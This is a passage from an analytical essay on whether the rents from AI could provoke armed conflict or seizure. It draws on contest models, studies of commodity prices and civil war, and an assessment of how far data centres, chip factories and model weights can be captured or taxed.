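Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider rivals who produce the prize themselves, dividing their resources between weapons and useful work. If both become more productive at the same rate, neither changes how much it arms. Uneven growth is more dangerous. In the simplest case, two equal rivals each have 100 units of resources and put 50 into weapons. If one becomes four times as productive as the other, it cuts its weapons to about 42 because its resources now produce more in useful work. The less productive rival raises its weapons to about 83 and wins two times out of three.

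By this logic, people left behind by the AI boom might turn to force because they have less to gain from ordinary work. But the model assumes that a more productive economy is no better at making weapons. AI that improves factories would probably improve drones too, so the richer side might well be stronger.

Armed rivals usually do better to settle than to fight, so arming need not lead to war. But as Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain, their weapons determine the least that each side will accept in a settlement. Drexler could therefore be right that great wealth makes open war unattractive, and rivals could still spend more and more on preparing for it.

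The effort may go into lobbying or lawsuits rather than fighting. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) use the same kind of formula for these contests, in which the two sides spend money on arguments. A bigger prize could lead them to hire more lawyers if the country has good courts, and more gunmen if it doesn't.

### Industries that need workers and industries that need capital

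The contest model takes the wage as given, but a boom that enlarges the prize may also change wages. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó 2008, published in a journal in 2011) lets both change at once. Its economy has one industry that relies heavily on capital, such as oil, and one that relies more on labor, such as farming in many poor countries. Workers can take a job in either industry or live by seizing what others produce, whether by stealing car stereos or joining a guerrilla army. They do whatever pays best, and the average looter takes less as more people loot.

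Suppose the price of oil rises. The oil industry expands and farming shrinks. Farms release more workers for each unit of capital than the oil industry can absorb at the old wage, so wages fall while the return on capital rises. Looting becomes more attractive because there is more to take relative to what a job pays. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 workers, raising the price of the capital-intensive good from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers wages by about 5%, raises the return on capital by about 11%, and increases the number of looters from 23 to 36.

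A new technology that makes the capital-intensive industry more productive has the same effect, even if it replaces no workers directly. In another example from the paper, the extra looting is so costly that the owners of capital end up poorer as well. Progress in the labor-intensive industry instead raises wages and draws people out of looting.

However, higher wages may not prevent an increase in looting, which depends more on the ratio between wages and the value of what looters can take than on whether workers are better off. In a second version of the model, capital cannot move between industries, which is more realistic in the short run. An oil boom then raises wages, but it can raise the value of what looters can take by more, in which case looting still increases.

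The theory also implies that an equal payment to everyone does not reduce looting, because looters receive it too. A subsidy for work reduces looting because people lose it when they quit their jobs. Under logarithmic utility, a guaranteed income might still discourage fighting if fighters risked losing it.

### Wages when compute can do all the work

AI could make labor-intensive work more productive, for example by helping nurses or builders get more done, or it could shift income from labor to capital by replacing office workers with data centers. The industry's largest known rents come from selling chips for data centers, which need relatively few workers once they are running.

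In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines an extreme case in which compute can do all economically valuable work and the amount of compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may not be. Compute eventually takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

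People can still earn money in this economy, because their work saves compute that has other uses. Suppose it takes 100 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce $0.50 of output elsewhere. The accountant can earn at most $50 an hour, however large the economy becomes. Output grows with compute while wages stay under their cap, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could one day perform 10<sup>54</sup> operations a second. By the estimates he uses, all human brains together perform fewer than 10<sup>28</sup>.

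Yet he also proves that workers as a group will earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people used to, they would produce enough to earn their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output. But competitive markets already maximize total output, so wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

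This is a strong argument against the idea that AI must make workers poor, but it has gaps. It fails if production also needs something else that is scarce, such as land or energy, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks AI would expand the supply of these things too, which would limit the damage. He adds that even if it did not, the combined total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, though workers who own none of these resources might not share in the gain. Workers in some occupations could also lose heavily while total wages rose. The proof also assumes secure property, so workers in the zone cannot count on their old income if a stronger neighbor can take its land.

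The incentive to fight could grow even if wages rise. Suppose the prize goes from 100 to 1,000 while wages double from 1 to 2. In the contest model, each side's effort rises from 25 to 125. In Restrepo's economy, the gap between output and wages keeps widening because output can grow without limit but wages can't. If force can capture a steady share of that output, his long-run case resembles the last row of the table much more than the middle one.

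The path to that point depends on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly as compute grows, though workers lose ground for a time when machines take over some of their tasks. If compute is plentiful and software is the limit, a breakthrough can suddenly cut an occupation's wages. Today's chip shortage looks more like the first case, but it may not last.

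Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, show in a formal model that low pay does not explain why poor countries have more civil wars, but helps explain why wars start when incomes fall. In the contest model, this may be because a country that is always poor has low wages but also little to win. After a sudden fall in income, wages are low now, but whoever seizes power can expect better years later.

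### Armies that need no recruits

These models mostly treat fighting as work for people. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that their main result holds only if looting uses more labor, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. Restrepo includes national security and policing among his likely bottlenecks, so in his model compute would eventually do at least some of that work. He does not consider what happens if someone uses compute to seize property.

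If machines do the fighting, *w* in the contest model becomes the cost of a machine, including the value of whatever its computers could otherwise have produced. With a prize of 1,000 and a wage of 10, each side fields 25 soldiers. If a machine can do a soldier's job at a cost of 1, each side fields 250 machines. High wages then no longer limit the size of armies, because nobody has to leave a job to fight.

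A machine's time still has other uses, which could favor peace. If fighting relies more heavily on capital than the rest of the economy does, Dal Bó and Dal Bó's result reverses, and an AI boom makes capital too valuable to waste on looting. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, however, rivals with ten times as much of the resource that makes both weapons and goods build ten times as many weapons. Restrepo expects growth to come from an increase in just such a resource, compute.

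Automation's effect on rebellions depends on who has the machines. Suppose a government and a rebel group compete for a prize of 1,000, and a unit of effort costs each of them 9. Each puts in about 28 units and has an even chance of winning. If only the government can buy machines that cut its cost to 1, its effort rises to 90, while the rebels' effort falls to 10 and their chance of winning to 10%. Automation could therefore make uprisings by the poor rarer even if their wages collapsed. High wages would do much less to prevent a coup or a war by a general or a president who commanded the machines.

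## What oil, minerals and crops show about wealth and civil war

Economists have used changes in world prices to test whether higher crop prices reduce fighting and higher oil prices increase it, as the theory of labor intensity predicts. No single farmer or guerrilla commander can change the world price of coffee, for example, so if violence in a coffee district changes after the price does, the price is a plausible cause.

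### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports coffee and oil, and for decades it had a civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a 2009 draft of an article published in 2013, Dube and Vargas tracked violence in about 900 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. As world coffee and oil prices moved, they compared violence in municipalities that grew a lot of coffee, or that produced or transported oil, with violence in the rest.

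The price of coffee fell 68% between 1997 and 2003. By the draft's estimates, this led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. The price of oil rose 137% between 1998 and 2005, which increased paramilitary attacks by 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and by 27% in the average municipality that transported oil.

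Violence therefore rose both when coffee workers became poorer and when the oil industry became richer. Dube and Vargas also offer evidence of why. Wages fell in the coffee areas, while paramilitary groups reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. In the oil areas, armed groups stole oil by drilling into the main pipeline, which had so many holes that it became known as the flute. Local governments there also collected more revenue, and armed groups took some of it by bribing or threatening officials. The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

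A switch from coffee to coca, the raw material of cocaine, does not seem to explain the violence, because satellite images show no unusual coca planting in the coffee areas. Nor did the government stop fighting the armed groups there, since its own attacks also increased. The pattern also holds for other exports. Violence fell when prices rose for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco, and it increased when prices rose for coal and gold. But because the method compares municipalities with one another, it cannot show how much of the violence was new and how much armed groups had moved from elsewhere.

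### Forty-six natural experiments

Colombia could be unusual. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched more than 3,300 records for studies in which world prices moved for reasons unrelated to the local conflict. They found 46 and could put 88 estimates from 37 of them on a common scale. Each estimate gives the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when a price rises by one standard deviation.

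| Commodity | Number of estimates | Fixed-effects average | Random-effects average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Several types together | 10 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| All | 88 | −0.001 | 0.004 |

Across all commodities, prices have no clear effect on conflict. But higher oil prices increase it, and that result is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001 by either method). Higher prices for artisanal minerals, such as gold and diamonds dug with simple tools, increase it slightly. Mining them employs a lot of people, which should discourage fighting, but they are also very easy to steal. Prices of minerals from large commercial mines show no effect, perhaps because rebels can't easily run such mines, though four estimates are too few to be confident.

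The crop result is less secure than it looks because its size depends on how the studies are averaged. The fixed-effects method gives the most weight to the most precise estimates and describes the average for these particular studies. The random-effects method allows the true effect to vary between places, so it is a better guide to places nobody has studied. It reduces the crop estimate by more than half, to −0.009. If the true average were zero, an estimate at least that far from zero would occur about one time in six.

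The true effects of crop prices also seem to vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. If these effects follow a bell curve centered on −0.009, higher crop prices increase conflict in about two settings out of five. Blair and colleagues suggest that these are places where farming relies more on capital. Higher banana prices, for example, worsened conflict only around large plantations. Their explanation fits the labor-intensity theory, but they proposed it after seeing which estimates were positive.

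These numbers all look tiny, partly because conflict is rare. If a place has a conflict in 1% of years, the standard deviation is about 0.1, or ten times the average. An effect of 0.010 then raises the 1% risk by up to 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth. The fixed-effects estimate for crops lowers the risk by up to a fifth. Very large price changes can have larger effects. Coffee prices rose 190% between 1993 and 1998, and Blair and colleagues calculate that this cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. Still, ordinary price changes seem to make a modest difference to a risk that depends mostly on other things.

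### Crop prices and full-scale civil war

Much of this research counts small clashes as well as wars. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found little sign that crop prices affect the start of civil wars. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) went back to their data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007. A civil war here means a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year. Ciccone traces their result to the way they built their price index.

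The index for each country averages the world prices of its exports, weighted by each export's share of the total. Suppose the price of coffee is 100, the price of cocoa is 400, and a country exports equal values of each. Because the index averages the logarithms of prices, it equals 200. If coffee then shrinks to a fifth of exports, the index rises to about 303, although neither price has changed. If coffee exports shrank because farmers were leaving an area where war was approaching, the index would show a price boom just before the war. Bazzi and Blattman let the weights change over time, with a lag of a few years. Ciccone holds them fixed, so only prices can move the index.

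When crop prices are averaged with fixed weights, a rise of one standard deviation over three years cuts the yearly risk that a civil war starts by about 0.5 percentage points, or 30% of the average risk. The reduction is about 40% after 1980, and about 60% in Sub-Saharan Africa in the same period. The effect is not statistically significant when the weights change over time.

The two methods' results differ less than this suggests. In Sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the estimate with changing weights is about half as large as the others but has the same sign. Several of the fixed-weight results only narrowly pass the usual significance tests, and the effect over the whole period is not significant if the index includes only each country's main export crop. Higher crop prices probably prevent some civil wars, but it is hard to say how many.

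### Does oil cause civil war?

*Oil and Conflict* (Cotet and Tsui, 2013) compared each country with its own past and found no link between the value of its oil reserves and the start of civil wars. A 2010 working paper by Cotet and Tsui reports the same result for more than 100 countries between 1930 and 2003. Early studies compared countries with one another and found more civil wars in those with oil. Comparing each country with its own past is a better method because oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and the Middle East was already different before anyone found oil there.

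Cotet and Tsui also used the fact that whether exploration finds oil is largely a matter of chance. They found that countries that struck oil did not reliably have more political violence afterward, but military spending rose in those that were not democracies. This increase could be what contest models predict when rivals arm over a bigger prize but settle. It could also mean that governments with oil money deter rebels who would otherwise have fought.

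Lei and Michaels (2011), in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, reached a different conclusion. They studied discoveries of fields with at least 500 million barrels of oil, or the equivalent in gas, in a panel of 193 countries between 1946 and 2008. Governments can encourage exploration but have little control over the year in which somebody finds a giant field. Four to eight years after a discovery, a country's chance of being in an armed conflict was 5 to 8 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 10%. The estimate was the same in the version published in 2014.

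The two pairs of economists measured different things. Cotet and Tsui looked mainly at whether a civil war began around the time of a discovery. Lei and Michaels, who agree that discoveries have no such immediate effect, looked several years later, when the new oil was flowing, and counted any conflict that killed at least 25 people in a year. They also focused on whether a conflict was under way, which depends on how long conflicts last as well as how often they start. A country that has one five-year conflict every 50 years is in conflict 10% of the time. If the conflict lasts eight years instead, the figure is 16%, even though no more conflicts have started. Lei and Michaels do find that more conflicts begin a few years after a discovery, but this effect is smaller than the effect on whether a conflict is under way.

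Most of the increase comes from countries with a recent history of violence. In countries that had an armed conflict in the previous ten years, a discovery added 11 to 18 percentage points to a risk that was already 37 to 39%. In countries that had a coup, it added 11 to 14 points to a risk of about 20%. In countries with neither, discoveries had no significant effect. Lei and Michaels also found no sign that household consumption increased after discoveries, so the oil gave people more to fight over without giving most of them more to lose.

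The average may also hide opposite effects of oil on land and oil at sea. Rebels can tap a pipeline or hold a well for ransom, but can seldom reach an offshore platform. Using data on 132 countries from 1962 to 2009, *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) found that higher oil prices make conflict more likely to escalate where more than about 38% of production is onshore, and less likely where the share is lower. For Iraq, which produces mostly on land, a price rise of one standard deviation increases the chance of escalation by 3 percentage points, or 28%. For Azerbaijan, which produces mostly at sea, it reduces the chance by 1.6 points, or 39%.

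This is awkward for the argument about AI wealth, because offshore oil revenue is more concentrated than onshore revenue, with nearly all of it going to the central government. But offshore oil does not always reduce conflict peacefully. Andersen and colleagues describe how Angola's government borrowed against its offshore oil, bought weapons and launched an offensive in 1999 against UNITA, the rebel group it had been fighting since 1975. The offensive destroyed UNITA as a conventional army and opened the way to the end of the war.

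### Two threats and one division

Angola's offshore oil strengthened a government that already had the upper hand. Wealth has a different effect when it lies under the homeland of people who are out of power. In the early 1970s, companies found large oil and gas fields in Aceh, in the north of Indonesia. Oil prices then quadrupled, and in 1976 a separatist movement took up arms, wanting more of the revenue for local people.

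Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Resource Concentration and Civil Wars*, explain why the two sides in such a case may be unable to agree. One group controls the central government, while the other is out of power and lives mostly in its own region. The group out of power can threaten to secede and keep its region's resources. The government can threaten to repress that group by force and control everything. Rebels have the advantage in a war of secession, fought on home ground far from the capital, while the government's army is stronger in a fight for the whole country.

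Suppose the country's resources are worth 100, an attempt at secession succeeds with probability 0.6, and an attempt at repression succeeds with probability 0.8. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they describe different wars, each started by a surprise attack from the side that wants it. If the region holds 80 of the resources, attempting secession is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to it. Attempting repression is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 to the center. A peaceful division would have to give the two sides 128 in total, but the resources are worth only 100.

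Losses from fighting lower what each side requires. In this example, a deal is possible only if those losses total at least 28, or 14 each if both sides lose the same amount. If the region holds only 20, it requires 12. The center still requires 80, so together they require 92 and can reach a deal even if fighting would cause no losses.

| Region's resources | Region requires | Center requires | Total | Combined cost of fighting needed for peace |
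|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 80 | 92 | 0 |
| 40 | 24 | 80 | 104 | 4 |
| 60 | 36 | 80 | 116 | 16 |
| 80 | 48 | 80 | 128 | 28 |

In general, let *R*<sub>1</sub> be the region's resources and *R*<sub>2</sub> the rest, *p*<sub>s</sub> the chance that the region wins a war of secession, *p*<sub>n</sub> the chance that it defeats an attempt at repression (0.2 in the example), and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> the costs of fighting to the region and the center. The region requires *p*<sub>s</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>, and the center requires (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>)(*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub>) − *c*<sub>2</sub>. These add up to more than the total, and war follows, if

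(*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>n</sub>)*R*<sub>1</sub> > *p*<sub>n</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>.

In Fearon's basic example only one war was possible, so the two sides' chances of winning added up to 1 and some deal always existed. Here each side prefers a different war. Neither can commit to not starting the war it prefers, so each attacks in the hope of surprising the other, and both fail to do so. Morelli and Rohner assume that the region's chance of winning is then halfway between its chances in the two wars, or 0.4.

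Even when peace holds, the center offers the region only enough to stop it from seceding. If each side would lose 15 by fighting, a region with 80 of the resources gets just 48 − 15 = 33 of them.

More wealth can also break a deal even if the shares stay the same. If all the resources in the last row of the table double in value, the combined cost of war needed to keep the peace also doubles, from 28 to 56. In the model, that cost is the income people lose from their other work. If that income doubled too, peace would be no harder to keep than before, so the danger comes from resource wealth growing faster than other income.

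### Where the oil lies

To test the model, Morelli and Rohner used maps of oil fields and ethnic homelands to measure how unevenly the fields were spread among the homelands in 157 countries between 1960 and 2008. Going from perfectly even to completely uneven adds 6.6 percentage points to the yearly risk that a civil war starts, which averages 1.5%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to 13 points. The total amount of oil had no consistent effect of its own, which fits Cotet and Tsui's result.

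A second test covers 1,120 ethnic groups between 1960 and 2006 and focuses on the 930 that were out of power and had data. When a group's homeland goes from having none of the country's oil fields to all of them, its yearly risk of entering a new civil war rises by 2.7 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 0.3%. When Morelli and Rohner compare each group only with its own past, the increase is 6.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The effect is stronger for groups that live close together. For groups farther than average from the capital, the increase is about 11 points, while nearer groups show no clear effect.

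Oil under the homelands of groups in government did not increase their risk. The estimate is slightly below zero, and the top of its 95% range is only about 1 point. This is good evidence for the model, because if oil attracted violence wherever it was, it should have raised their risk too.

The maps take their ethnic boundaries from a 1964 Soviet atlas and record the area of oil fields, not how much they produce. Measurement errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created this one. The evidence is also stronger on why wars start than on how long they last. When each group is compared only with its own past, its share of the oil has no significant effect on whether it is at war in a given year.

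*The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) used data on the distance from oil fields to borders and found that geography also matters a great deal for wars between countries. In the paper's theory, war is more likely when at least one of two neighbors has oil, when the oil is close to the border, and when both have oil but one side's is closer. An army can seize a field near the border without conquering much else. But if both countries' fields are equally exposed, an attacker risks losing its own.

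### Poor oil producers and rich AI producers

Most of this evidence comes from places unlike the United States, where most AI compute is. The countries in Blair and colleagues' collection are on average 40% as wealthy as the world average and two-thirds more prone to conflict. Ciccone's data leave out rich countries. Norway and Canada have a lot of oil and no civil wars, which fits Lei and Michaels' finding that oil discoveries have no significant effect where there has been no recent violence.

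Groups out of power that acquire all of a country's oil show the largest relative effect here. Their yearly risk of civil war rises about tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. If AI wealth had the same relative effect in a stable country with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the risk would rise to only 1 in 1,000. Even that increase would matter, because a civil war in a country with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic. But no study has shown that a tenfold increase applies to such a country.

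The price studies also measure effects within a few years of a price change that may soon reverse. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, temporary falls in income are more likely to cause fighting than lasting poverty is. But AI could permanently lower some people's wages while greatly increasing the wealth that could be won by fighting, and we can learn little about that from swings in coffee prices.

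Finally, an oil field usually survives a war. Morelli and Rohner assume that fighting destroys other income but leaves the value of the resources intact. Suppose instead that either kind of war would destroy half of the region's 80. Secession would then be worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 to the region, and repression would be worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 to the center. The two sides would need only 72 of the 100 available in peacetime to match what they expect from war, so they could agree even if fighting had no other cost.

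## Whether AI wealth can be seized, taxed or only destroyed

Premise 3 of the argument holds that AI rents are appropriable, meaning that somebody can take and keep them by force or political power. Whether this is true depends on more than the size of the rents. The winner of a war over an oil field can usually pump the oil, but the winner of a war over a chip factory may be left with machines that no longer work.

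Capturing an asset is profitable only if the captor can take it intact, run it, keep it supplied and sell what it produces. Failure at one stage can destroy most of the value even if the others go well. If an asset is worth 1,000 to its owner and a captor preserves 90% of the value at each of the four stages, the captor ends up with about 656. If it preserves 90% at three stages but only 5% at the supply stage, it ends up with about 36. In the contest model, with soldiers who cost 1 each, cutting the prize from 1,000 to 36 shrinks each side's army from 250 soldiers to nine.

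### Grain, cassava and the first states

Some of the best evidence that ease of capture matters comes from early farming. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that states arose where crops were easy to take, whether or not the land was especially productive. Grain ripens in a short season, so people have to store it, and a tax collector can carry it off to feed a distant court. Farmers can dig up cassava in any month, but it soon rots, and roots like it are about 70% water, which makes them hard to move. The usual account, which goes back to Adam Smith, instead attributes the rise of states to farmers growing more food than they needed, with the surplus feeding rulers, officials and soldiers.

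A collector can take grain even if farmers have no surplus when he arrives. If he takes grain they need, the population shrinks. The remaining farmers each have more land and produce more, so he can keep taking the extra grain.

Mayshar and colleagues tested the theory with records of more than 1,200 preindustrial societies. Rulers might have made people plant grain, so they predicted each society's crop from how many more calories the local land could yield from grain than from roots. Societies that relied on grain had more levels of political authority. Those that relied on roots had about as few as societies that did not farm, and land productivity had no positive effect of its own. The researchers found a similar result when they studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after Columbus.

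The evidence isn't conclusive. Land that is good for grain is usually also productive (the correlation is just under 0.8), so the two effects are hard to separate. Mayshar and colleagues also accept that grain could have led to states in other ways, for example because villages needed leaders to manage shared stores.

In one formal model, owners can choose assets that are harder to take. If a collector takes 30% of the grain and none of the roots, farmers will plant grain only where it yields at least 43% more than roots. AI companies can similarly build in countries where they expect governments to take less.

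### The debate over conquest

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined 20th-century occupations of industrial societies and found that ruthless invaders could suppress opposition and force people to collaborate. Many scholars of war used to think that conquering a modern country could not be profitable, because a nationalist population would strike, sabotage and resist. Liberman asked only whether an occupation was profitable once an army was in place, and left out the cost of the war.

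Occupied France paid Germany 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, and in 1943 the payments equaled 55.5% of French output, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, a summary of research by three economists. Germany needed fewer than 40,000 occupation officers for most of that time because the French government stayed in place and handed over the money.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects that this kind of evidence comes from countries that were easy to conquer, which are probably also easy to occupy. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France. The one postwar case, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, looks like a bad investment. In 1988 a report put the yearly subsidy to these allies at $17 billion, which shocked the Soviet premier.

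His main argument is that advanced economies now yield less to an invader even if nobody resists. A conqueror who captures a factory that makes car transmissions still needs engines and body panels from other countries. Building new plants, converting old ones and buying the parts all cost money. Foreign customers will gradually find other suppliers, since the factory might be bombed or come under sanctions. Investors will also hold back, because nothing stops an invader from breaking a promise not to confiscate their money. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, its soldiers searched the banks' computers and found that the deposits had already gone abroad.

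Brooks does not think the gains from conquest have fallen to zero, and he says there are too few modern conquests for a strong test. He also allows that a conqueror could charge a high price for a part that customers cannot get elsewhere. Unlike most car parts, TSMC's most advanced chips have hardly any substitutes, so an invader that kept its factories running would have enormous leverage. But those factories depend on ASML, which also has no substitute.

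AI could weaken parts of Brooks's case. He argues that an occupier cannot easily tell whether an engineer is thinking or shirking, and that close supervision discourages new ideas. Liberman's answer was that computers and cameras help the police more than the resistance, and AI strengthens this answer. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, an occupier would also lose less when the engineers fled.

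Brooks adds that rich states rarely need to conquer what their companies can buy. But Chinese companies can no longer buy the best chipmaking machines. According to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, the two companies are not allowed to export their most advanced equipment to Chinese manufacturers. Export controls remove the peaceful alternative to seizing the machines, but they do not make the machines easier to capture.

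A war to seize an asset may not be worthwhile for a rich country, even if the asset is easy to run. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz 2021) estimates what the United States and Iraq could each gain by conquering the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf. A more productive country needs fewer people and machines to win, but gives up more by taking them away from other work. The paper finds that the second effect is larger, because most investment in innovation since at least 1950 has had civilian aims. If AI improved weapons faster than it improved the rest of the economy, conquest could become profitable again.

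### Five assets in an invader's hands

The table gives rough judgments, not measurements, of how a foreign army would do with an oil field and four kinds of AI asset.

| Asset | Take it intact | Run it | Keep it supplied | Sell the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | Usually | Yes, with hired engineers | Mostly | Yes, perhaps at a discount |
| Data center | Perhaps | Yes, if some staff stay | Power, but few new chips | Mostly at home |
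| Chip factory | Unlikely | Not for long | No | Yes, if it could make any |
| Model weights | Yes, as a copy | Yes, with enough compute | No new versions | Mostly in secret |
| User base | No, users can leave | Yes, for a while | Needs an up-to-date model | Only to users who stay |

The chip factory is the hardest of these to exploit. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral (2024), ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced machines if China invades Taiwan, and ASML has assured the Dutch government that it can do so remotely. Disabling them might not be necessary, because the machines, which cost more than €200 million each, need many technicians who would be unlikely to stay, as Evertiq's *ASML* points out.

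Taiwan's economics ministry has also argued that China could not keep the factories running. 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, cites the ministry and other experts as saying that interrupted imports and unstable power would soon halt even undamaged factories. In July 2026, however, the ministry dismissed a former Intel chief's warning that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy, as Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports. The two statements are compatible, since the factories may cope well with a short interruption and still fail in a long war. But neither is disinterested, because the ministry has good reason to persuade China of the first and to reassure TSMC's customers with the second.

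Some American strategists have proposed blowing up the factories if China invades, so that it would have less to gain. If the ministry is right, this would reduce China's gain very little. A Beijing commentator on Taiwan, also cited by 蕃新聞, recommends instead that China guarantee TSMC's property rights and freedom to manage itself after unification. In effect, the commentator admits that force alone cannot capture most of the company's value. But after taking the island, China would have to convince engineers and foreign suppliers that it would keep this promise, which is the difficulty Brooks describes.

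A data center is easier to run, at least for a few years. It needs power, water and a modest staff, and its chips keep working under a new owner unless someone has locked or wiped them. But it loses value quickly. An oil field that earns 100 a year for 30 years earns 3,000 in total. A data center that starts at 100 a year and earns 30% less each year, as newer chips appear, never earns more than about 333 in total. The legal owner can buy new chips, but an invader under sanctions probably cannot.

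A data center is much easier to wreck than to capture. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as inputs that a rival can attack, and notes that cheap long-range drones can threaten buildings worth billions. The paper's model is qualitative, so it does not show how much AI capability a country would lose from a given attack.

Model weights are the numbers that a trained AI system has learned, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the system. Because weights are data, a thief can copy them without an invasion, and the owner keeps the original. The thief can use the model but doesn't get the owner's customers or the next version of the model. Chipmaking knowledge can also be stolen, though more slowly. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged a former TSMC manager with copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC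 manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind. Such theft moves valuable knowledge between countries, but this report classes it as espionage rather than conflict.

A platform keeps its user base only while people are in the habit of using it. Someone who takes over the platform can seize the servers and the list of accounts, but users can switch to another AI system unless their work and records are stuck in the old one. Only a government can easily stop them from leaving, by blocking the alternatives.

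### Armies, factions and governments

A government with lawful jurisdiction can tax an asset's income and leave its suppliers, staff and customers in place, whereas an invader usually has to replace them. The government can also tax income from goods made abroad, as the United States can with Nvidia's profits on chips from Taiwan.

By the earlier estimate, about $61 billion of Nvidia's operating income in its latest quarter was rent. A tax that took half of it would raise about $30 billion a quarter, far more than an invader could hope to get from TSMC's factories, and would still leave Nvidia with operating income of about 41% of revenue. The estimate is rough, and investors might put less money into new chips if they expected the tax to continue.

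A government can also take more from a data center after it is built than before. Suppose a planned data center would earn 100 in one country and 80 in another. Before construction, the first country can take at most 20 without losing the project. Afterward, the owner can ship out the chips but not the building or its power connection, so the government can take more. Owners can foresee this, and they may build elsewhere unless they trust the government to keep the original terms.

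Nationalization gives the government control of a company, but it may not give it much wealth. The company's market price already includes the rent that investors expect, so the government gains only if it pays less than that price, and then other investors will worry that they are next. The government may also lose the people who design the products. These are milder forms of the problems Brooks finds with conquest, because courts and elections restrain a government at home but not an invader.

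Licensing lets officials decide who may export chips, build a data center or connect to the grid. They can charge for a license or attach conditions to it, and the threat of refusing one can be worth far more than any fee, as with China's export licenses for gallium.

A domestic armed group would find it harder to profit from a data center than from an oil field. Colombian paramilitaries could drill into a pipeline and sell the oil, but a group has no similar way to siphon off computing time. It could steal the chips, which are small, valuable and already attract smugglers, but only once. It could also demand protection money by threatening to cut the power lines, but the operator would pay no more than the cost of its best alternative, such as hiring guards or moving the work to another site.

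The group would do much better to capture the government, because it would then control the tax office and the licensing authorities, as Germany in effect did in France. AI wealth gives a faction more reason to attempt a quick coup than a long civil war, since engineers and suppliers might keep working after a coup, but a long war would drive many of them away. Even a successful coup might not be enough, because new rulers in Washington would still depend on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, and foreign governments could cut them off.

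### Whether anyone can live on AI rents

Critics of the comparison with oil argue that AI cannot support a rentier, someone who lives off an asset with little work. An oil field's owner knows roughly how much oil he has, and the oil keeps its value if he does nothing for a year. The owner of a leading model has to spend nearly everything he earns on the next one, because rivals are always building something stronger or cheaper.

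This is a good description of model developers such as Anthropic, whose compute bills are rising fast. But the rents may go to the owners of chips, power and land. Suppose only one site with a grid connection is available, and ten developers with equally good models could each make a profit of 50 a year there before rent. They will bid against each other until the rent is close to 50. The landlord gets nearly all the profit without knowing anything about AI, and fiercer competition among developers strengthens his position.

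Chip designers are in between, since Nvidia also has to keep improving its products to protect its rent. Even the rent on land could fall if new power lines opened up more sites. If every layer became competitive, users would get most of the gains through lower prices, and no concentrated rent would be left to capture.

The objection matters less for a government that can tax every layer. If profits move from Nvidia to the companies that own data centers, the United States can still tax those profits, because the companies are American taxpayers too. A private owner or an invader who holds only one layer loses the profits when they move to another.

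### Fighting for a prize and fighting to deny it

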